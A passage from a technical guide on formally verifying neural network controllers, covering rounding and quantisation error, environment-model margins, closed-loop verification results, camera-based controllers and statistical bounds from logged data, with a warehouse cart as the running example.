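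If the evaluator's own team trained the network in the ordinary way, rounding is therefore mostly a concern when the margin is tiny. If the network comes from an untrusted supplier, the evaluator needs an explicit bound on the rounding error, because neither high accuracy nor a proof that assumes exact real arithmetic rules out tampering.

### Counterexamples that fail on other hardware

Rounding affects "violated" verdicts too. In the 2025 verification contest, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke the property on one machine but not on another, which they had not seen in earlier contests. They scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that came within 10⁻⁶ of breaking the property.

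| Tool | Rank, no tolerance | Rank, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | Wrong results, no tolerance | Wrong results, tolerance 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 2 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 4 | 4 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 5 | 6 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 7 | 7 | 55 | 437 |

NNV and nnenum swapped places, and the number of wrong results rose from 62 to 495. The tolerance made more counterexamples valid, and each of these could cause another tool's "holds" result to be counted as an error.

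Some of those "holds" verdicts may still have been right. Suppose a network's lowest possible output is 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the property is that the output is always positive. The property is true, but with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the input that gives the lowest output counts as a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance changes the problem in this way, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct.

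The 2026 contest used a stricter rule. A counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers run it on fixed versions of the software on an ordinary processor. If the output breaks the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is valid and can count against rival tools. If the output breaks the property only with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns its points, but its rivals are not penalised. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases remain, because the reference program also rounds.

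An evaluator should replay a counterexample on both the deployed hardware and a reference machine. If the property fails on only one of them, the network has practically no margin at that input. A counterexample that fails to replay does not show that the component is safe, because a software update could bring the failure back.

### Rounding the weights

*Quantisation* stores numbers as small integers, typically with 8 bits, together with a scale. With a scale of 0.01, the weight 0.3047 becomes the integer 30, which stands for 0.30. An "8-bit" network can run in different ways. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) studies a scheme in which only the weights are integers, and the program converts them back and calculates in floating point. The weights are therefore rounded, and the results can still depend on the order of additions. In other schemes,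 the intermediate results are integers too.

Quantisation creates a different function, so a proof about the original doesn't automatically apply to it. Using more bits does not always help. For example, the one-weight network y = 0.3x, with x between 0 and 1, satisfies the property y ≤ 0.31 with a margin of 0.01. The table shows the effect of rounding the weight to the nearest multiple of a step, where each halving of the step takes one more bit.

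| Step | Rounded weight | y ≤ 0.31 for every x? |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.25 | holds |
| 1/8 | 0.25 | holds |
| 1/16 | 0.3125 | violated |
| 1/32 | 0.3125 | violated |
| 1/64 | 0.296875 | holds |

The property holds with the coarsest steps, fails with finer ones and then holds again. It always holds with steps of 1/64 or smaller, because rounding moves the weight by at most half a step, which is less than the margin of 0.01.

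*How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) shows that a real network can be robust with some number of bits and lose that robustness with more. It also shows that analysis methods for real-valued networks often give false answers about the quantised versions. An engineer who has proved that the 6-bit version of a network is robust therefore cannot assume that the 8-bit version is too.

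Test accuracy is a poor substitute for a new proof. In *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026), a selection rule based on accuracy chose a 4-bit version of a small photograph classifier. That version disagreed with the original on 16.7% of test images. Accuracy can stay the same when some answers improve and others get worse, but a proof about the original covers only the original answers. The disagreements were concentrated near the original network's decision boundaries, where small margins are expected.

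Some guarantees do have a clear threshold for rounding error. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (Li, Leong and Chaffey, 2026) studies networks that compute their output by solving an equation in repeated steps. A margin calculated from the weights guarantees that a solution exists and that the steps converge to it. The guarantee still holds if rounding changes the weights by less than a threshold based on that margin. In tests on handwritten digits, the calculation failed to converge with three or four bits and converged with five or more. Training the network to account for rounding restored provable convergence at four bits.

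### A new proof or an old one

The most direct solution is to verify the quantised network itself. Giacobbe and colleagues translated the network's exact bit-by-bit calculation into a logical formula and gave it to a solver. *QVIP* (2022) instead uses integer linear programming, which searches for whole numbers that satisfy linear constraints. Either way, the proof covers the rounded weights without using up any margin, and it also covers the arithmetic if the deployed program uses the same integer operations.

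In theory, verifying a quantized network need not be much harder than ordinary verification. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that for the usual linear specifications the problem remains in NP, as is the real-valued problem. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that specifications about individual bits make the problem PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP. In practice, tools for integer networks are less developed, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that these networks need fundamentally different representations from the ones α,β-CROWN and Marabou use.

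Another approach is to bound the difference between the old network's outputs and the new one's. *Differential verification* does this by analysing both networks together over the whole input region. If the original proof has a margin of 0.1 and the outputs never differ by more than 0.03, the new network has the property with a margin of at least 0.07. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the error from quantisation using zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes that can represent how errors in different neurons depend on each other. *CEG4N* (2022) chooses a small number of bits for each layer, checks whether the quantised network is equivalent to the original and, if it finds a counterexample, uses it to choose the numbers again.

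Murray notes that differential verification assumes both networks run in real arithmetic. If the new network runs in floating point, the evaluator has to subtract a second amount for rounding during the calculation.

The old proof can also save work when there is no bound on the difference. The small network from the first section, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.5, took nine bounding steps to verify, and the final proof used five pieces. After the faulty export described earlier, which changes a weight from 1 to 1.001, the verifier can start with the same five pieces and bound each again. The lowest bound is now 0.249 instead of 0.25, so y is still positive everywhere, and the recheck takes five steps instead of nine. If one piece had failed, the verifier could have split only that piece. This also works after fine-tuning, although a large change to the weights may make the old pieces useless.

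### A bound for every order

When a network runs in floating point and nobody controls the order of additions, the evaluator needs a bound that covers all orders. Fortunately, there is a simple one. In the standard model of rounding, each addition returns the exact result multiplied by 1 + δ, where δ is at most u in size. For 32-bit numbers, u is 2⁻²⁴. When a program adds n numbers, none of them goes through more than n − 1 additions, whatever the order. The total error is therefore at most

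((1 + u)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

*TAO* (2025) derives a nearly identical formula for adding numbers one after another, and Murray uses a version that holds for any order of addition. For 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ in double precision, the error bound is about 4. The exact sum is 1, so every order must give a result between about −3 and 5, a range that includes both 0 and 1. The bound is large because it depends on the sizes of the numbers before they cancel. For the same reason, large values inside a network are a warning sign even if its outputs look normal.

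In a more typical case, a neuron adds 20 products whose absolute values total 10. The computer also rounds each product once, so the exponent becomes 20. The error is at most about 0.000012 with 32-bit numbers, but it can reach 0.098 with 16-bit numbers, where u is 2⁻¹¹.

Errors also pass from layer to layer. If D is the bound on the error after one layer, the bound after the next is aD + b, where a is the most that the layer can amplify an incoming error and b is the new error that it adds. Murray applies this rule through the whole network and subtracts the result from the margin. An input passes if

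m − Lr − E₁ − E₂ > 0

Here m is the winning score's lead over a rival, L is the Lipschitz constant of that lead, and r is the radius of the region. E₁ bounds the rounding error at the centre of the region, where the program measures m, and E₂ bounds it everywhere else in the region. Without E₁ and E₂, this is the ordinary check for real arithmetic.

The loss of certificates varies widely between datasets. On handwritten digits, the share of test images with a certificate fell only from 95.74% to 95.50%, but on small photographs it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%. Murray recovered about half of the loss on photographs, raising the share to 32.95%, by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the actual differences. A network of the same design for handwritten characters lost only about one percentage point, so network size was not the main reason for the loss on photographs. With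 16-bit numbers, the method certified nothing.

A bound that holds for every order of addition still relies on the standard model of rounding. Murray avoided running the networks in TensorFlow, a common machine learning library, because its 32-bit calculations replace very small numbers with zero. Some fast methods for image layers rearrange multiplications as well as additions, so a bound for ordinary sums does not cover them.

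### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-point arithmetic, which uses integers with a fixed scale | Additions give the same result in any order, provided that no number overflows | Rounding is coarser, and the network needs a new proof or enough margin |
| Fixed order of operations | The program is repeatable, and a verifier can follow its exact steps | The network may run more slowly, and any change of library or hardware can change the order |
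| Bound over all orders | The proof survives changes in the order of additions | The bound uses up margin and may be too large to be useful at low precision |

Fixing the order is harder than it sounds. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, PyTorch lets users fix the choice of algorithm, but the ONNX runtime does not. The verifier also has to model the program, not just the network file. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes studies that do this by writing the network as a C program and giving it to a software verifier. Murray reports that the largest network in that paper's benchmark has 170,000 parameters, and that the verifiers solved few of the tasks.

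For classifiers, a program can also check the top score's lead over the runner-up while it runs. If quantisation changes each score by at most ε, a lead of more than 2ε guarantees that the original network would give the same answer. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) uses this idea to send inputs with a small lead to the original network. Sending a quarter of the inputs there recovered 85% to 93% of the accuracy lost to quantisation. To preserve a proof, the cut-off must be at least 2ε, where ε is a proven bound. The paper instead sets the cut-off so that a quarter of a sample of inputs falls below it, which improves accuracy but does not guarantee that the two networks agree on the remaining inputs.

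### The first deduction from the cart's margin

The warehouse cart's small processor works with 8-bit integers, so it runs a quantised version of the network. The verifier proved that the original network keeps the next offset within 0.9 of the centre, which leaves a margin of 0.1. To find how far quantisation can move the cart, the engineers bound the difference between the two networks' steering commands for every offset from −1 to 1, then use the model f to convert it into a difference in the next offset. That difference is at most 0.04, including the effect of rounding intermediate results.

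The quantised network therefore keeps the next offset within 0.9 + 0.04 = 0.94, leaving 0.06 of the margin. This estimate is cautious because the offset that comes closest to the edge may not be the one where rounding has the largest effect. Verifying the quantised network directly might give a tighter bound. All the additions use integers, and the engineers have checked that none can overflow, so the order of the additions requires no further deduction from the margin.

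The error does not build up over time, because 0.94 is still inside the range where the one-step proof starts. But the 0.04 must be a proved bound over the whole lane. If the engineers had only compared the networks at a thousand offsets and taken the largest difference, the networks could still differ by more at an offset between two of those tested.

If coarser rounding could move the offset by 0.15, the total would be 1.05 and the argument would fail. The network might still be safe, but the engineers would need a new proof. With 8 bits, 0.06 remains for other errors, such as a difference between f and the real cart's motion.

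## How much error in the environment model a proof can absorb

The real warehouse cart will not move exactly as the environment model f predicts, because tyres wear and floors slope. A proof can still cover the real cart if this model error has a known limit and the proof has enough margin to absorb it. After the deduction for 8-bit arithmetic, the remaining margin is 0.06.

### Invariant sets, Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

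Proofs about systems that run indefinitely usually rely on one of three mathematical objects.

An *invariant set* is a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. Under f, the lane from −1 to 1 is an invariant set, because every step that starts in the lane ends within 0.9 of the centre. An invariant set proves safety for all time if it contains every starting state and no unsafe state.

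A *Lyapunov function* V, the falling energy from the Lorenz example, proves that a system settles. It is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. The cart's proof doesn't show that the cart settles, because a cart that moved to 0.9 from every offset would satisfy the proved bound and stay near the edge of the lane forever. If the engineers could also prove that each step at least halves the offset, V(x) = |x| would be a Lyapunov function, and the cart would approach the centre.

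A *barrier function* b proves safety without requiring the system to settle. It is zero or more on the states where the system should stay and negative elsewhere. In continuous time, the usual condition is that b changes at a rate of at least −αb, for some positive constant α. The system may approach the boundary quickly while b is large, but at b = 0 the rate cannot be negative, so the system cannot cross. *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues, 2026) defines a *control* barrier function, which requires that suitable control actions exist in every state. The cart moves in discrete steps, and its barrier function is b(x) = 1 − |x|. The proof shows that any step starting with b at zero or more ends with b at least 0.1.

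### The margin rule

Each of these conditions requires some quantity h to be at least zero for every state in a set. Suppose the verifier proves that h is at least m under the model, and model error changes h by at most e. In the real system, h is then at least m − e, so the condition still holds when

e ≤ m

If the condition is strict, as when V has to fall, e must be smaller than m.

Engineers usually know the error in the system's motion rather than the error in h. If h has Lipschitz constant K, an error of at most d in the next state changes h by at most Kd, so the rule becomes Kd ≤ m. For the cart, h is 1 minus the cart's next distance from the centre, so K is 1 and a sideways error of 0.03 uses up 0.03 of the margin.

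*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues, 2022) applies this rule to systems whose equations are unknown. One network learns how the system moves, and another serves as V. A solver then proves that V falls faster than a rate β under the learned motion. If the slope of V is less than M and the learned motion is wrong by less than β/M, then V also falls in the real system. For example, with β = 0.2 and M = 4, the error must be less than 0.05. A steeper V leaves less room for error, so the training also penalises steepness. V stops falling at the resting point, so it can't fall faster than β there, and the solver's check leaves out a small ball around that point. The proof therefore shows that the real system gets close to the resting point, but not that it comes to rest there.

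A barrier proof with no margin can still be useful. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) restates a known result: if model error lowers the rate of change of b by at most e, that rate is still at least −αb − e. The real system can cross b = 0, but this lower bound reaches zero at b = −e/α, so b can fall no further. With e = 0.03 and α = 0.5, b never falls below −0.06. The system is still safe if the real danger starts below −0.06 and the proof also covers the states where b is between −0.06 and 0.

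### The second deduction from the cart's margin

To bound the error in f, the engineers test the real cart on a grid of points, each of which combines an offset with a steering command. At every grid point, the cart ends its step within 0.01 of where f predicts. Between grid points, the engineers rely on the error's Lipschitz constant, which is 1. Every situation the cart can meet lies within 0.02 of a grid point, so the error is at most

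0.01 + 1 × 0.02 = 0.03

The real cart therefore ends each step within 0.94 + 0.03 = 0.97 of the centre. It stays in its lane, and 0.03 of the margin is left.

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, derive this formula and use it to find the region where a robot can trust a learned model. The formula uses the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the model and the real system, which can be much smaller than either one's constant. Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues instead add the two constants. If the cart and its model each had a constant of 1, their formula would give 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.05, leaving 0.01 of the margin.

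The Lipschitz constant is usually the hardest number to justify. Measurements alone cannot prove it, because a seam in the floor might cause a narrow spike in the error between two grid points. The engineers have to derive the constant from the cart's mechanics or list it as an assumption. Knuth and colleagues estimate theirs from samples, so each estimate is large enough only with a chosen probability. Their guarantee needs three such constants, and if the probability is 95% for each, the combined probability falls to about 86%. They also assume that the same command in the same state always has the same effect. If the cart's wheels sometimes slip, one measurement at each grid point is not enough.

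Suppose the error bound were 0.08. The total would be 1.02, so the proof would no longer apply. The cart could still be safe, because 0.08 is only an upper limit and the largest errors might push the cart towards the centre. A finer grid may solve the problem. If the 0.08 consists of a measured error of 0.01 and a distance of 0.07 to the nearest grid point, halving that distance lowers the bound to 0.045, which fits within the remaining 0.06.

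The bound can also vary from state to state. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) computes such a bound for the difference between a mathematical model and a more realistic simulator, again from samples and a Lipschitz constant. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) extends the method to noisy simulators, where the bound holds with a stated confidence. The cart's engineers could add a varying error range to f and run the verifier again. A large error where the cart has plenty of room would then not make the proof fail.

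### Errors that build up over time

The cart's proof considers every position in the lane at each step, so f does not have to predict where the cart will be in a minute. Without an invariant set, a proof has to track the model's predictions over many steps, and errors can build up.

Let E be the distance between the real state and the predicted one. In one step, the model moves two states that are E apart to states that are at most aE apart, where the growth factor a is the model's Lipschitz constant. Model error adds at most d, so the distance after the step is at most aE + d. The table shows this bound for d = 0.01 when the prediction starts from the correct state.

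| Steps | Growth factor 0.9 | Growth factor 1 | Growth factor 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

If each step multiplies the error bound by 0.9 and then adds 0.01, a bound that starts at zero never exceeds 0.1, because 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.1. With a factor of 1.1, the bound reaches about 0.57 after 20 steps, which is more than half the distance from the centre of the lane to its edge. After 50 steps it is about 11.6, more than ten times the distance to the edge, and too large to show that the vehicle stays in its lane.

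A system can have an invariant set even if its growth factor is above 1. Two carts that start close together might drift apart for a while and still both stay in the lane. An evaluator who sees a proof that covers only a limited time should therefore ask whether the designers looked for an invariant set.

### Approximate simulation relations

Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, developed a general way to compare a model with a system that it matches only approximately. Older methods required the two to produce identical observations, which is too strict for physical systems. An *approximate simulation relation* with precision ε pairs states of the real system with states of the model. In the form that *Dynamic Quantization based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2020) gives, it must satisfy two conditions:

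1. The observed values of two paired states differ by at most ε.
2. For every step the real system can take, the model can take a step that leads to another pair.

If every real starting state has a partner among the model's starting states, the real system always stays within ε of some path of the model. In the example with a growth factor of 0.9, one can pair all states at most 0.1 apart, because they are still at most 0.1 apart after a step. With a factor of 1.1, no fixed distance works, because states ε apart can end up 1.1ε + 0.01 apart.

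If the real system always stays within ε of the model, a safety proof for the model also covers the real system, provided the proof enlarges the unsafe set by ε. For example, if a robot stays more than ε from a wall in the model, the real robot never touches the wall. When each step multiplies the existing error by 0.9, a fixed ε is enough for unlimited time. With a factor of 1.1, the proof has to enlarge the unsafe set further at every step, so safety transfers only over a short time. To show that the real system reaches a goal, the proof has to shrink the target region instead. Exact properties don't transfer, because even if the model stops exactly at the centre of the target, the real system is only guaranteed to come within about ε of it.

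Small errors in a model's probabilities at each step can add up to large errors over many steps. Suppose the model never fails, but the real system fails with probability 0.01 at each step. The real system has about an 18% chance of failing within 20 steps, and over unlimited time it is certain to fail. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) shows that probabilities over unlimited time can differ greatly between states that count as approximately equivalent. In its example, this happens because states that can reach the target are paired with states that cannot.

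Proving safety alone requires only a weaker relation, *reachset conformance*, in which the set of states the model can reach at each time step contains every state the real system can reach. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) ranks it as the weakest of three common relations, and *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes it as necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties. Engineers can widen the error ranges in a model until its reachable sets contain all their measurements, but a check against a finite number of measurements does not prove conformance. The safety proof must also compute reachable sets with the same algorithm as the conformance check, or a more conservative one. Otherwise, the sets in the proof might be too small to contain the measurements.

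The model can even have fewer variables than the real system. Bousias and colleagues start with a barrier function for a simple model that treats a drone as a point whose acceleration the controller sets directly. They transfer it to the full equations of a quadrotor by finding the simple model's state closest to the quadrotor's and subtracting a margin that depends on the mismatch. The new barrier function kept the quadrotor from colliding with obstacles in a navigation task.

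### Closed-loop verification in practice

The 2026 contest that Sasaki and colleagues describe shows what tools can prove about a network and its surroundings together. Four tools worked on 12 benchmarks with between 2 and 12 state variables. They use *reachability analysis*, which computes a set for each moment that contains every state the system could be in, then compares these sets with the specification. The benchmarks divide into 23 cases:

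| Best result from any tool | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Proved for the whole starting set | 14 | cruise control, quadrotor |
| Violated | 7 | airplane, one double pendulum |
| Proved only for a smaller starting set | 2 | balancing a pole on a cart, spacecraft docking |

One tool's proof for the pole covers 40% of the range of each of four variables, which is 2.6% of the volume of the starting set. The docking proof covers a quarter of the volume of its starting set.

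The quadrotor has 12 state variables, and its proof covers five seconds of flight. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, took 33 seconds to complete the proof. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN, took 58 minutes and split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach proved the property only for a starting set one hundredth as wide in each of six variables.

Nearly all these proofs assume the equations of motion are exact. Only the simple car mentioned earlier allows for error, as a tiny disturbance in its acceleration. In simulations, that car reaches its target only at the last moment, so there is little room for a larger error. The results tables list each verdict and its running time but no margin, so readers cannot tell from them how much model error a proof could absorb.

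In two benchmarks, a small change in the model reverses the verdict. In the first, a network balances a pendulum and updates its command every 0.05 seconds, and three tools proved that it meets the specification. The fourth tool, immrax, supports only continuous updates. With continuous updates, the pendulum reaches the required range too late from one corner of the starting set, so the verdict is "violated". In the second, a collision avoidance system advises a pilot who can choose among several accelerations. For an aircraft that starts by descending at 22.5 feet per second, the verdict is "holds" if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration and "violated" if the pilot always chooses the worst one.

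The contest report also contradicts itself once. Its table lists immrax's result for the attitude control of a rigid body as a violation, but its text calls it a proof. Anyone who relies on that result should check the published output files.

### Neural Lyapunov and barrier functions

The contest's proofs cover at most 40 seconds. For guarantees without a time limit, researchers increasingly train networks to serve as Lyapunov or barrier functions. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that most methods for designing safe controllers with neural barrier functions assume full knowledge of the system and rely heavily on solvers that scale poorly to deep networks.

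*SCORE* (2026) tested how such methods scale on a simple linear system. Within ten minutes, methods that combine neural networks with these solvers handled at most two state variables. SCORE's own method handled 500, but its guarantee is statistical. Full proofs are therefore still mostly limited to small systems. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data*, for example, the solver dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions for a system with three state variables, in which a controller keeps an iron ball floating at a set height.

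Several recent papers make checking more efficient. *Hyperlyve* (2026) divides the state space into regions where the Lyapunov network is linear and checks them in parallel, using the exact nonlinear equations of motion. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks whose design guarantees positive values away from the resting point, so the verifier has fewer conditions to check. The paper leaves systems with more variables to future work. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains on whole sets of states instead of single points. Once training converges, the barrier function is valid without a separate verification step. An evaluator should still ask for a separate check, because a bug in the training program could produce an invalid barrier function.

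Some proofs use an approximate model from the start. One benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe replaces a quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. This makes verification easier because the verifier doesn't have to handle functions such as sine and cosine. But a "holds" verdict then applies only to the approximation. To extend it to the original equations, an evaluator needs a bound on the approximation error and a margin large enough to cover it.

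### Cameras and image generators

The cart's sensor reports its offset directly. If a network steers by camera, the environment model also has to predict the camera's images, and nobody can write an equation that does this.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a second network that generates images. Their controller steers an aircraft along a runway using images from a wing-mounted camera, which are reduced to 8 × 16 pixels. The generator receives the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent other variation, such as how much of the dashed centre line is visible. The generator and controller together form a single network with four inputs instead of 128, which is small enough to verify.

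The researchers divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if its heading is not too far off. They also proved that an aircraft with a heading error below 10 degrees moves to a small region near the centre within 16 seconds. Both guarantees cover only images that the generator can produce. The researchers also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends, so the proof covers fewer images than the original generator could make.

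To apply the margin rule, an evaluator needs a limit on how far any real image can be from the nearest generated one. Katz and colleagues measured this distance for their 10,000 training images, which came from a flight simulator and showed a 200-metre stretch of one runway. These measurements correspond to the cart's grid points, but nothing corresponds to the cart's 0.02. Even with only ten brightness levels per pixel, there are 10¹²⁸ possible images, and nobody can say exactly which of them a camera might record. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) assumes such a limit exists, on the grounds that the generator has enough training data and flexibility.

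Verifiers have improved faster than the argument that the environment model matches the real environment. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, studied a car that uses a camera to brake for an obstacle. An earlier verifier had left 3,868 of the benchmark's 10,000 cells undecided. Their method decided all 10,000, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in each of the other 3,464. For a version with colour images, they trained a generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities, such as the lighting, and decided more than 80% of the cells. Physical inputs make it clear which conditions a proof covers. However, they trained the generator on simulated images, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera.

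A generator that makes proofs easier may also represent fewer of the conditions that the real system will meet. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a generator that produces one image for each state. Its images were closer to the camera's than those of an earlier type of generator, and the sets of reachable states were 2 to 637 times smaller. But Akinwande and colleagues point out that a generator with one image per state cannot represent changes in the surroundings, such as different lighting. Some of the gain in precision may therefore come from leaving out these changes.

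An image generator may be unnecessary when the geometry of a scene is known. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) splits a scene into objects and calculates how each can move in the image, which gives proven limits on every pixel. The paper tests this on three standard control tasks with simple graphics, including balancing a pole on a cart. A real runway also has shadows, rain and skid marks. Until someone can bound their effect on the image, an evaluator should report such a proof as a guarantee about generated images only.

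## Guarantees when the environment model is learned from data

The bound on the cart's model error assumes that the same steering command at the same offset always has the same effect. If the wheels slip, the cart can end its step more than 0.03 from where f predicts, and the proof does not cover that step. Engineers cannot predict individual slips, but they can bound the probability of a slip by counting those in the log. The guarantee then includes a probability and, because the log contains limited data, a confidence level.

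### From logged transitions to a bound

Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, describe the usual procedure for an MDP with unknown transition probabilities:

1. Log transitions. Each entry records a state, the action taken there and the next state.
2. Count how often each next state followed each action, and put a confidence interval around each probability.
3. Combine these ranges into an interval MDP.
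4. Compute the worst result that any model within the ranges allows.
5. Report that result with the confidence of the ranges.

In an earlier example, a system in state s fails with probability 0.1 at each step, stays in s with probability 0.5 and succeeds with probability 0.4, so it eventually fails with probability 0.2. Suppose the engineers don't know these probabilities, so they log 1,000 steps from s and see 100 failures, 500 stays and 400 successes.

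Hoeffding's inequality turns these counts into ranges. With n observations, the true probability lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the observed share, except with a probability of at most δ. The engineers want 95% confidence in all three ranges together, so they use δ = 0.05/3 for each. The distance is then 0.049.

| Next step | Observed share | Range | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 0.1 | 0.051 to 0.149 | 0.149 |
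| Stay in s | 0.5 | 0.451 to 0.549 | 0.500 |
| Succeed | 0.4 | 0.351 to 0.449 | 0.351 |

In the worst case, failure has the highest probability its range allows, success has as little as possible, and staying has the rest. The probability p of eventually failing satisfies p = 0.149 + 0.5p, so p is 0.298. In the best case, p is 0.102. With 95% confidence, the probability of eventual failure is therefore between 0.10 and 0.30. Ten times as much data, with outcomes in the same proportions, would narrow this range to between 0.17 and 0.23.

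In a larger model, the worst choice in one state depends on how dangerous the next states are, so the model checker chooses again in every round of value iteration. A certificate like those of Chatterjee and colleagues can confirm a probability calculated for an MDP but cannot show that the ranges contain the true values.

Continuous systems need an extra step, because a log rarely contains exactly the same state twice. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao et al., 2023) converts the system into a finite model and uses noise samples to bound its transition probabilities. Some of the resulting interval MDPs have hundreds of millions of transitions. *Data-Driven Control via Conditional Mean Embeddings* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) learns the system's random motion from logged trajectories. Its probability ranges cover both the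 learning error and the error from making the model finite, and the paper tests the method on a temperature controller.

### Two bounds on wheel slip

The cart's engineers decide in advance to log 1,000 trips. The wheels slip in 2 of them, an observed rate of 0.2% per trip. If each trip in a ten-trip shift independently has a 0.2% chance of a slip, the chance of at least one slip in the shift is 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or about 2%.

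Two slips are too few to estimate the rate precisely, though, and the true rate could be several times higher. The table also gives upper limits at two-sided 99% confidence, which allows a 0.5% chance of error on each side.

| Method | Slip rate per trip | Chance of a slip in ten trips |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate, no allowance for error | 0.2% | 2% |
| Clopper–Pearson interval, upper limit | 0.92% | 9% |
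| Hoeffding's inequality, upper limit | 5.3% | 42% |

The Clopper–Pearson method gives the highest slip rate that could still plausibly produce this log, which here is 0.92%. At that rate, the engineers would expect about nine slips in 1,000 trips, and the chance of seeing two or fewer is 0.5%, the cutoff below which the method rejects a rate.

The width of the range given by Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on how many slips occurred. The same width must also cover an event that happens half the time, whose count in 1,000 trips has a standard deviation of about 16. For an event with a rate of 0.2%, the standard deviation is only about 1.4, so the range is far wider than a rare event requires. If the slip rate were 5.3%, the chance of two or fewer slips would be less than one in 10²⁰, yet Hoeffding's range still includes that rate. Hoeffding's upper limit would fall to the Clopper–Pearson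 limit for 1,000 trips only after about 50,000 trips with the same share of slips.

Both limits are valid, so the engineers can use the lower one, provided they chose the method before looking at the data. The proof covers only trips without slips, although a slip does not always push the cart out of its lane. The engineers can therefore be 99% confident that the cart has at least a 91% probability of staying in its lane for a whole shift. This assumes that trips are independent and have the same slip rate, and that the proof's other assumptions hold.

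### Dividing the allowed error among many transitions

A model with 500 unknown probabilities needs 500 ranges, one for each. If each range has a 1% chance of being wrong, several could easily be wrong. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) divides the allowed error equally, so for 1% overall, each range gets 0.002%. The chance that at least one range is wrong is at most the sum of the individual chances, so all 500 are right with 99% confidence, even if errors in different ranges tend to occur together.

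The ranges widen only modestly because their width depends on the logarithm of the allowed error. Hoeffding's ranges become 47% wider. If the slip rate were one of 500 unknown probabilities, its Clopper–Pearson limit would rise from 0.92% to 1.6%, and the limit for a shift would rise from 9% to 15%.

*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) prints a formula that divides the width of the range by the number of transitions, instead of dividing the allowed error. With this formula, ranges would become narrower as the model grows, when they should become wider. An evaluator should check which quantity the program divides.

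Estimating fewer probabilities also helps. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that when an action has only two possible outcomes, a range for one probability is enough, because the other follows from it. They also skip transitions that cannot affect the answer, such as those inside a part of the model that always leads to the goal. The table shows how many samples the standard method used and how many were enough, with these improvements and better intervals, to get a result at least as precise.

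| Model | Samples, standard method | Samples, improved method | Width of the final range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address protocol with a deadline | 61,140 | 455 | 0.04 |
| Pac-Man game | 1,560 | 99 | 0.17 |
| Consensus protocol | 5,520 | 754 | 0.34 |
| Wireless network with a deadline | 2,483,520 | 179,046 | 0.91 |

The improvements greatly reduced the data needed, but some results are still very imprecise. The standard method needed 2.5 million samples to produce a range of width 0.91, which is nearly worthless because every probability lies between 0 and 1.

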